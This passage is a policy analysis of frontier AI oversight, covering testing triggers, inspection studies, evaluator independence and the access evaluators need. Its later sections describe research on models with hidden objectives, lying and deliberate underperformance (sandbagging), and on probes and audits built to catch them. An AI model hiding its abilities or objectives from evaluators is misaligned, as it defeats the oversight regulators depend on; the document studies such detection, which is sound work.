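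General scores are therefore better as a reason to ask questions than as an automatic trigger. A jump on a specific dangerous task, such as a first successful attack on a hardened network, is easier to interpret, but the regulator also has to learn about it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would let federal evaluators request a developer's own figures on how much of its AI research happens without human review, which would help them detect one kind of jump that outsiders can't see.

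**A substantial modification** is easy for a developer to report, but developers change their models constantly. Testing after every new feature would occupy the regulator with trivial updates, but if only big changes counted, a series of small ones could add up to a big one without triggering a test. Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Neither update would have met a five-point trigger, although together they raised the score by 9.5 points. Measuring each change from the last tested version, rather than the last released one, would solve this.

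**A whistleblower's report** may be the only sign of trouble inside a company. An employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and may have seen only part of the evidence. Many employees will stay silent to protect their jobs and shares. The regulator shouldn't demand proof before acting, since the test is meant to provide it. It could ask whether the report is specific enough to check. A complaint that "safety is a joke here" is too vague. If the report says "the team stopped the pathogen test on March 3 and never finished it," the regulator could request that week's records, which might settle the matter in a day.

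**Conflicting results** from two testers, or from a tester and the developer, are a good reason to order another test because at least one side may be wrong, though often both are right and only their methods differ. For example, one team may have spent longer on the model or switched off its safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, so a small gap between the two companies' models proves little. The two sides should compare their methods before anyone orders a third test. This trigger misses cases where all the testers make the same mistake or where only one test exists.

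**Expert alerts**, like those the EU's scientific panel can send, come from people who should be able to tell a new danger from a familiar one. But experts can still raise alarms about dangers that turn out to be theoretical, and they may know less about a developer's internal models than its junior engineers do. Alerts are therefore most useful for dangers that outsiders can discover by using or studying released models.

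A regulator that relies only on these six triggers will test the developers that produce the most warnings, and those may be the most open developers rather than the most dangerous.

### Chosen and random inspections in Gujarat and California

Regulators in other fields have tried both choosing their targets and drawing them at random, and two studies have measured the effects unusually well.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, separate from the Gujarat trial on auditors' pay. The experiment roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random but still chose its usual visits itself. The extra visits improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits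 the regulator chose.

The experiment gave plants more inspections, and the extra ones were not targeted. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. They estimated that half the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while the plants expected to be dirtiest might get ten. An inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had rather poor information about which plants were polluting.

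In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Relative to the uninspected group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign of damage to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

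These results are compatible. The California study shows that a random inspection can be much better than none, but it didn't compare random inspections with chosen ones. The Gujarat study did, and found that chosen inspections were better.

The threefold figure from Gujarat shouldn't be applied to AI. It comes partly from a model of one regulator, which dealt with hundreds of plants and had visited many of them before. An AI regulator might deal with five developers. It can monitor all of them, so its hardest choice is which model and which question to test, and it has no long record to guide it. The finding that officials with imperfect information can still choose better than a lottery does seem to apply to AI. But neither study covered a regulator whose government had a quarrel with one of the companies, so they don't establish whether officials would still do so under political pressure.

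The California result applies best to problems that managers can fix once they expect an inspection, such as careless access to model weights or skipped safety procedures. It applies less to a dangerous ability that the developer itself hasn't noticed. Researchers also couldn't repeat the study on AI developers. Injuries are common enough to count across 818 workplaces, but catastrophes are so rare that five companies would give no usable comparison.

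### Five tests for twenty models

A hypothetical example shows what a regulator gives up by leaving some of its choices to chance. Suppose 3 of 20 covered models have a serious fault and the regulator can run 5 tests in each round. For simplicity, suppose also that a test always finds the fault if there is one.

If the regulator picks all five models at random, each has a 3 in 20 chance of a fault, so it finds 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 faults on average. If it instead follows warnings that are right half the time, it finds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 on average. Following warnings finds more faults than random selection as long as the warnings are right more than 15% of the time.

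If the regulator reserves one test for a randomly chosen model, the four tests based on warnings find 2 faults on average. That leaves 1 fault among the other 16 models, so the random test finds about 0.06 faults (1/16) on average.

| How the regulator chooses | Faults found on average |
|---|---|
| 5 at random | 0.75 |
| 5 on warnings | 2.50 |
| 4 on warnings, 1 at random | 2.06 |

With one test reserved for the random draw, the regulator finds 0.44 fewer faults per round, a loss of about a sixth. But developers can no longer avoid tests just by keeping warnings from getting out. If five developers had equal chances in the draw, and the regulator ran four rounds a year, each would have a 59% chance of at least one random test that year. That gives them a real incentive to keep their models in good order, but only because there are so few developers.

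The regulator also learns from random tests about the faults its warnings miss, though slowly. With a 1 in 16 chance per test, it would need 11 random tests to have an even chance of finding at least one such fault.

How many fewer faults the regulator finds depends on which warning it gives up. If its fifth warning had a 10% chance of being right, replacing it with a random test would reduce the expected number of faults found by less than 0.04. So a regulator with a few strong warnings and some weak ones should replace the weak ones with random tests. A law could still require at least one random test a year, because officials who want to target a particular company can always describe their fifth warning as strong.

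## Choosing and paying the evaluator

An evaluator who could lose a client or a job by reporting bad results has a reason to soften them. The four main arrangements for choosing and paying evaluators differ in who can drop or fire the evaluator.

| Evaluator | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What bad news may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | The agency | Mainly taxpayers | The agency's leaders, under political pressure | Political support, and access where testing is voluntary |
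| Experts the regulator appoints | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Later work for developers |
| Licensed private firm | The developer, from those with a license | The developer | The developer, though only the regulator can revoke the license | The client |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body, using its own staff or contractors | Mostly the industry | Its management and board | The goodwill of its funders |

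Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but they have political superiors. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a recent request that officials at CAISSI, the American testing center, report informally to a White House office. The request doesn't show that anyone altered a result, but it matters for a regulator that may have to test a company the president likes or is quarreling with.

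Experts appointed for a single case, as under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, are less exposed to both pressures. The developer can object to them but can't fire them. They still have a reason not to offend developers, who are the main customers in the small field they return to afterward.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and hire their own licensed verifiers. Fathom argues that competition will improve the verifiers' methods. But a developer might choose the firm that wrote the mildest report last year over the one with the best tests.

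### Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of evaluator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates stockbrokers. Industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

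The AI body would set benchmarks for which models count as frontier and write the tests for those models. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, no one could deploy a frontier model in the American market unless it passed them. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to have its own tests, which developers couldn't see in advance and train their models to pass.

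Industry would provide most of the money because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint the board, who could remove its members, or whether a company could cut its contribution after a bad result, and the body's independence would largely depend on those details.

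*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that support for Demis Hassabis's plan grew within a week. By contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* welcomes Hassabis's plan as an improvement but warns of a heightened risk of regulatory capture. It argues that a FINRA for AI would need a body to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

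Hassabis does propose federal oversight, so the disagreement is partly about how strong it should be. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. An overseer that only received an annual report would be much weaker. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can act against one without risking much of its funding. If five AI developers paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the evaluator's budget. A compulsory levy at a rate set by the government would remove the threat to withhold money, but developers could still shape the tests while they remained the evaluator's main source of expertise.

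### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Bullock warns that auditors will compete to cause developers the least trouble. This has been hard to test in AI, but the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested it on factories in a two-year randomized trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

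Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The system already had safeguards that AI lawmakers might consider sufficient. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

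The audit system still worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

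- **Assignment.** They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

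The researchers also arranged back-checks at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors in that system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles of soot and dust, a common air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false reading was least likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

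Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come simply from giving the work to more honest firms. But some false reporting continued, with a suspicious number of readings still just below the limit.

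Average pollution also fell at the plants with the new audits, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive better information and act on it. The plants had reason to fear this, since the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. Honest auditors might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored their reports.

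The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A high fee alone, for example, wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor.

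### How much of this an AI regulator could copy

Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year. An AI regulator might have three that could do the job, and fewer after ruling out those with conflicts of interest or without the right specialty. A lottery among so few wouldn't add much. The regulator, rather than the developer, can still choose the evaluator, give its reasons, and avoid sending the same firm to the same developer every time.

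Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it works even with one evaluator. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the regulator could pay the evaluator the same fee whatever the result. The fee has to cover serious work, or the regulator will get the equivalent of an audit without measurements, such as a report that relies on the developer's own scores.

Assignment, payment and back-checks work better together. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from each of three developers. One of them has a dangerous model and will drop the verifier for reporting the danger. An honest report leaves the verifier with $10 million. If the verifier passes the model, it keeps all $15 million unless someone catches it, in which case it loses its license and earns nothing. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the verifier earns $12 million on average from a false report, $2 million more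 than from an honest one.

If the developer controls the contract, the verifier earns more by being honest only when the chance of getting caught lying exceeds one in three. If the regulator assigns and pays the verifier instead, the verifier loses no money by reporting honestly. It earns $15 million by telling the truth and an average of $12 million by lying, so back-checks at the Gujarat rate are enough, at least if they always catch a lie.

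Repeat checks wouldn't always catch a wrong result in AI. A pollution reading is fairly easy to repeat, but a second team that tries to get around a model's safeguards may fail because it has less time or skill, even though the first team was right. The regulator could reduce such disagreements by having the developer preserve the tested version of the model and requiring the first team to record its prompts, tools and settings. The checkers could then repeat the same test before trying anything new.

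Government staff would be well suited to checking evaluations, since they would have to repeat only a fifth of the work. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks belonged to a separate class of auditor and could never audit those plants themselves, so they weren't judging their direct competitors.

The FRONTIER Act may already let the regulator send in a firm that the developer didn't hire. Section 5(h) lets the regulator order "a licensed IVO" (an independent verification organization) to prepare a report in order to reproduce earlier findings. It doesn't require this to be the IVO the developer hired, and the bill's access rule also refers to "an IVO" in general. But the bill doesn't specify who would pay the second firm, and the developer might dispute its right of entry. One added sentence could let the regulator select the evaluator for any as-needed test and pay it from a levy.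 Developers could still choose the firms for their routine assessments.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. If the regulator rewards them for agreeing with a second team, both may stick to familiar tests, and an evaluator who finds something new may look inaccurate. If it pays for each fault they find, they will report trivial ones. It might be better to give evaluators a model with a hidden fault that the regulator knows about, and see who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea in economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Such a test would measure skill as well as honesty. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, but an honest AI evaluator may miss a dangerous ability, and better incentives can't fully solve that.

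### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's preferred model for AI oversight is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. But the FAA delegates much of that work to the manufacturers' employees. Boeing paid the people who checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of bad data from a single sensor.

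The House transportation committee found in its final report, in September 2020, that this delegation created inherent conflicts of interest and had weakened the FAA's oversight. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some employees with FAA duties knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with such duties perceived potential undue pressure.

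This is strong evidence against letting a developer's own staff act as the government's evaluators, but weaker evidence against using outside firms, whose employees don't depend on a Boeing manager for promotion. The committee also found that in some cases FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts after Boeing objected, so government staff aren't immune to pressure either. An AI agency would need to protect its testers from their superiors as well as from the industry.

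### The PIP breast implants

The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. European law required a certifier to approve the manufacturer's quality system, and PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a German patient's case, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice. It never examined the business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

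The Court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the certifier had to take every step necessary to find out. This resembles an as-needed test, except that the firm that first decided whether to investigate was being paid by the manufacturer. In 2021, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

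TÜV Rheinland followed its certification routine at PIP for ten years and still missed a basic deception. An AI verifier that only reads a safety framework and interviews staff could make the same mistake. The case doesn't establish that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fee. PIP was deliberately hiding the silicone, and a government inspector who gave notice and looked only at the prepared documents could also have missed it. So changing who pays would not have been enough. Someone also had to test an implant or compare the company's purchases with its production. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

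### The EU's and the FRONTIER Act's independence rules

The European Commission's July implementing regulation sets out how the Commission will choose experts for Article 92 evaluations. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also check for contracts from at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other developer. Checking for contracts with other developers is useful because an expert who works for a competitor may have a reason to be too harsh.

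Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. The high standard of proof for this last ground should make it hard for a developer to remove an expert merely by complaining.

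The Commission considers an expert's recent contract with a developer, but the contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. That seems sensible while most people who have tested a frontier model have done so under an agreement with its developer, because a strict ban could leave only experts who have never tested one. But the rule then depends on the Commission's judgment, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for accepting a conflict of interest.

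The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sounds stricter. To get a license, a verifier must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The regulator must write rules on conflicts of interest, and verifiers must report their sources of funding and revenue and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The regulator must revoke a license if a material change compromises the verifier's independence, if the verifier's plan proves misleading, if the verifier seriously departs from that plan, or if its methods become obsolete.

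The bill doesn't define independence from the industry, and a verifier's main clients would be a handful of AI companies. For the separate yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. Neither ban would apply to licensed verifiers unless the regulator extended it to them. The bill also doesn't limit how long a verifier can serve one developer or specify when the developer may dismiss it. A developer could end the contract after a critical report and hire another licensed firm.

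The threat of losing a license does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier that recommended an adequate fix can keep its license even if the developer ignores the advice, so it has a reason to put bad news in writing. But a developer can drop a strict verifier this year, while a lenient one may not lose its license until a failure years later, if ever. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Its auditors could look for developers that changed verifiers after bad reports.

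### Later jobs, free model access and shared funders

An evaluator may hope to work for the developer one day. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the part of the EU regulation that covers the Commission's experts has an express rule on this. But when outside lawyers or experts see the Commission's confidential file on a developer's behalf, the regulation requires them and the developer to promptly inform the Commission if those advisers later join the developer or a competitor. This duty lasts for three years after the investigation ends.

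The same duty would make sense for evaluators. A regulator could also bar them for, say, a year from joining a developer they have tested. A longer ban covering the whole industry would in theory protect independence better, but it would probably drive away the best people, since few other employers need their skills. Any ban should come with pay for the waiting period, or only people with savings will accept the work.

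Free access to models is harder to classify. A one-off grant for a particular investigation, like the one METR got from OpenAI, gives the evaluator little incentive to favor the developer, because the evaluator can't spend it on anything else. An evaluator that relies on free credits for all its research is more vulnerable to pressure, since the developer can withdraw them without breaking any contract for the test itself. The EU's reference to shared "resources" might cover this, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on funding might too, if the regulator counted credits as funding. The regulator should count them at their market price. When the regulator orders a test, it could require the developer to give it access to the model, and then pass that access on to the evaluator.

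Shared funders can create a conflict of interest even when the evaluator and the developer have no dealings with each other. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives a nonprofit evaluator $10 million a year. A finding that cut the value of the shares by 5% would cost the foundation $50 million, five times its yearly grant. The evaluator's director could work this out even if the foundation never mentioned it. The FRONTIER Act would make the evaluator report the grant to the regulator, but wouldn't clearly require it to find out what shares its donors own. A regulator could ask evaluators to name their largest donors, and ask those donors to disclose any large stakes in AI developers.

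## Setting the evaluator's access

An order to test a model has to specify what the evaluator may see and change. The evaluator needs enough access to answer the regulator's question, but access beyond that exposes trade secrets for no benefit. Suppose a regulator hears that a chatbot could help criminals attack a water company, although it refuses whenever anyone asks.

### What each kind of access can answer

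Evaluators who can only send questions and read the replies have black-box access. They can test whether the model's refusals hold up when a customer tries hundreds of phrasings, but they can't tell whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, which hasn't been trained to refuse and runs with its filters off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) still classes testing this version as black-box access, since the evaluators only send questions and read replies.

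Output probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different reply. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer with "Sure" instead of refusing. That chance matters if the chatbot has millions of users, but evaluators who ask 1,000 times have a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. With access to output probabilities, they could read the probability from a single query.

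Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it turns a question into a reply. Evaluators can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them, such as those that suggest the model is lying. Probes can help evaluators assess a model's honesty when the reply alone isn't enough.

Evaluators with full access to a model's weights (white-box access) can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to break its safeguards. They can also retrain the model to test whether someone who stole it could restore an ability that safety training had suppressed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

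Training records can show where a model's behavior came from and whether its training data included the test questions. Logs show what the model or the staff did. Neither fully replaces access to the model, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI when they could read the main model's transcripts but could not rerun the model.

Evaluators also need time to use their access. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The researchers propose three standard packages of access. Even the most basic includes 20 business days, a version of the model without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. The middle package, which they think developers could provide today, adds output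 probabilities and retraining on the evaluators' own data. The deepest adds full access to the model's internals, which they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators with only black-box access will mostly find the failures they think to look for, because nobody can try every possible input. A model might misbehave only in response to one odd phrase. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

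One example is a model that tailors its answers to the user's politics. Evaluators who can only query the model would have to compare many of its answers to conservative and liberal users. If they could also see the model's activations, they could use a probe to check whether those activations encode the user's politics. If the probe can't recover this information, the model is less likely to be using it, though the probe may just be too weak.

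Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It produces evidence about the actual system, works on any design, and lets auditors repeat a test easily. Both papers can be right, since a minimum isn't always enough. A regulator still needs to know how much each further level of access adds, and whether more queries could add as much.

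### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, later measured this by varying how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had, using probe size as the measure of computing power. They trained probes for three tasks and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
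|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In all three tasks, the auditor first saw only the model's answer, then its raw score or word probabilities. Access to the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal computation) came next, starting with the one nearest the output.

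To measure fairness, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's yes-or-no predictions were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

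This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a hiring program accepts 40% of one group and 30% of another. An auditor who checks 50 applicants from each group would typically misjudge the ten-point gap by about nine points. With 5,000 from each, the typical error falls to about one point. Access to the program's internal layers wouldn't make up for a small sample.

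In the swapped-answer case, a dishonest developer ran the classifier on a different input and reported that answer as the real one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the prediction, the probe's score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Averaged over all the query and computing budgets, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. When the auditor could see more than the prediction, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

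The developer in this experiment swapped the input but didn't fake the activations. A real developer might try to fake both, although Goyal and colleagues think activations from several layers would be harder to fake than one answer. An evaluator who runs the model directly wouldn't have to rely on the developer to report either.

**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

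In this task, more transcripts could almost replace access to the model's hidden layers. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden-layer access, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. Having both more transcripts and hidden-layer access raised the average to 0.98. The tradeoff also varied by model. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

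The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which models changed their answers under pressure to avoid harm, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more examples of the original kind tended to make results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a good score on the kind of lie a probe was trained on as proof that it can catch others.

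The experiment has other limits. The small classifiers take only five numbers as input, so the first two results may not carry over to a frontier model. A trained probe is a crude substitute for an auditor, who would read the answers and change tactics. The probe also needs labeled examples, and someone investigating a new model may have no confirmed lies to train it on. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

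"Computing power" here means only the size of the probe, not the computation needed to run an AI agent for days on a simulated network. The deepest access Goyal and colleagues tested was reading activations. They didn't test retraining, versions without safeguards or training records, so their finding that further access adds little applies only to reading more layers.

### Searching for hidden objectives

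In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports giving evaluators deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The game also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

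Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behavior was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but did worse overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

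The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and often failed to use good evidence, so skilled people might get more out of activations. Still, the result is a good reason to try less demanding methods first. An order for query access should also specify which kinds of query it covers, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let an evaluator give the model raw text to continue or write the first words of its reply.

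A model that hides its abilities is harder to evaluate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that questioning the models failed to expose hidden underperformance and probes gave mixed results, but retraining reliably drew out their full ability. Retraining also improved some honest models, so it couldn't reliably identify which models had been hiding abilities. This limitation matters if a regulator wants to prove deception, but much less if it only wants to know what a model can do.

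### Article 2: the same access as the developer's own staff

On paper, European law already allows the deepest of these tests. The European Commission's implementing regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, the Commission can demand interface access, internal access, and access to the source code, weights, and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while evaluators interact with the model.

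The list is open-ended and can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If a developer's researchers can run the model without safeguards, retrain a copy and read its activations, the Commission can ask to do the same. This standard is practical because the regulator doesn't have to predict every tool a developer will build. A developer would also find it hard to argue that a kind of access is technically impossible when its own staff use it.

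The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so an order to check the fix for one jailbreak could hardly justify a request for the model's weights. The Commission sets a deadline for providing access, but Article 2 doesn't guarantee evaluators a minimum number of days for testing.

The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If evaluators find 20 prompts that defeat a safeguard, a developer who can read those prompts in its logs could block them before the next round of tests without fixing the underlying weakness. The March draft would have let the Commission order the developer to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, but the final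 text omits "and remove".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the draft's access powers. Writing for the institute, Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that naming the forms of access reduces the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may demand. Uuk also thinks interface tests miss some systemic risks, and points to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as not robust to deliberate underperformance. Uuk worries that logging could let a developer watch the tests and adapt the model's behavior.

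Uuk asked the Commission to specify that evaluators could test models with and without their safeguards. The final Article 2 doesn't mention versions without safeguards. The Commission could probably still get them where they exist, since the article's list is open-ended, but an order should name them.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to much of this. It argued that weights are valuable trade secrets and a target for governments and organized crime. Someone who obtained them could retrain the model for another purpose. BSA also warned that governments with weaker security or legal protections would demand the same access once Europe had it.

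These objections apply mainly to tests that would require a copy of the weights to leave the company, and BSA itself suggests secure environments in which the developer keeps custody. The dispute is therefore narrower than BSA's request to remove weight access from the regulation implies. The Commission could state in each order that the weights must stay where they are.

BSA also wanted to remove the power to "modify" a system's state, because an evaluation shouldn't change how a live product behaves. But retraining and some tests on activations require changing the model. Evaluators could make these changes to a separate copy, which would protect customers without ruling out the tests.

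BSA and CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade group, wanted clearer limits on when the Commission could go beyond interface access. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to request any model access only as a last resort. That would suit a narrow question about a product on sale. But after a serious incident, requiring evaluators to try every weaker method first could waste the days when the evidence is freshest. The better rule is to start with the least access that could answer the question, even if that means deep access from the start.

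The groups' strongest objection concerns logging. CCIA Europe points out that the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately, and that developers need logs to do so. If a thief stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the developer might not notice. BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on.

Such a protocol seems workable. A developer can record who connected, when, and how much data left its systems without recording the evaluators' prompts. The Commission could keep the full record itself and open it if either side suspected theft or misuse. Article 2 leaves room for this compromise because it allows the Commission to switch off logging only as far as necessary.

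### Secure rooms, limited accounts and duties of secrecy

Evaluators can have deep access to a model without having unrestricted access. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which evaluators submit their analysis, and the developer's machines run it on the real model and return only the results. Evaluators could first develop their tests on a mock model. But some results could let a clever recipient reconstruct parts of the real one. Somebody therefore has to check unusual requests and settle disputes about them, and the developer shouldn't do this alone.

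Evaluators who need more freedom can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors already work at the sites they inspect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. On-site work takes more staff time and travel, but it keeps the weights in the building and lets evaluators try new ideas without waiting for someone to extend an interface. Embedded evaluators would have this access continuously.

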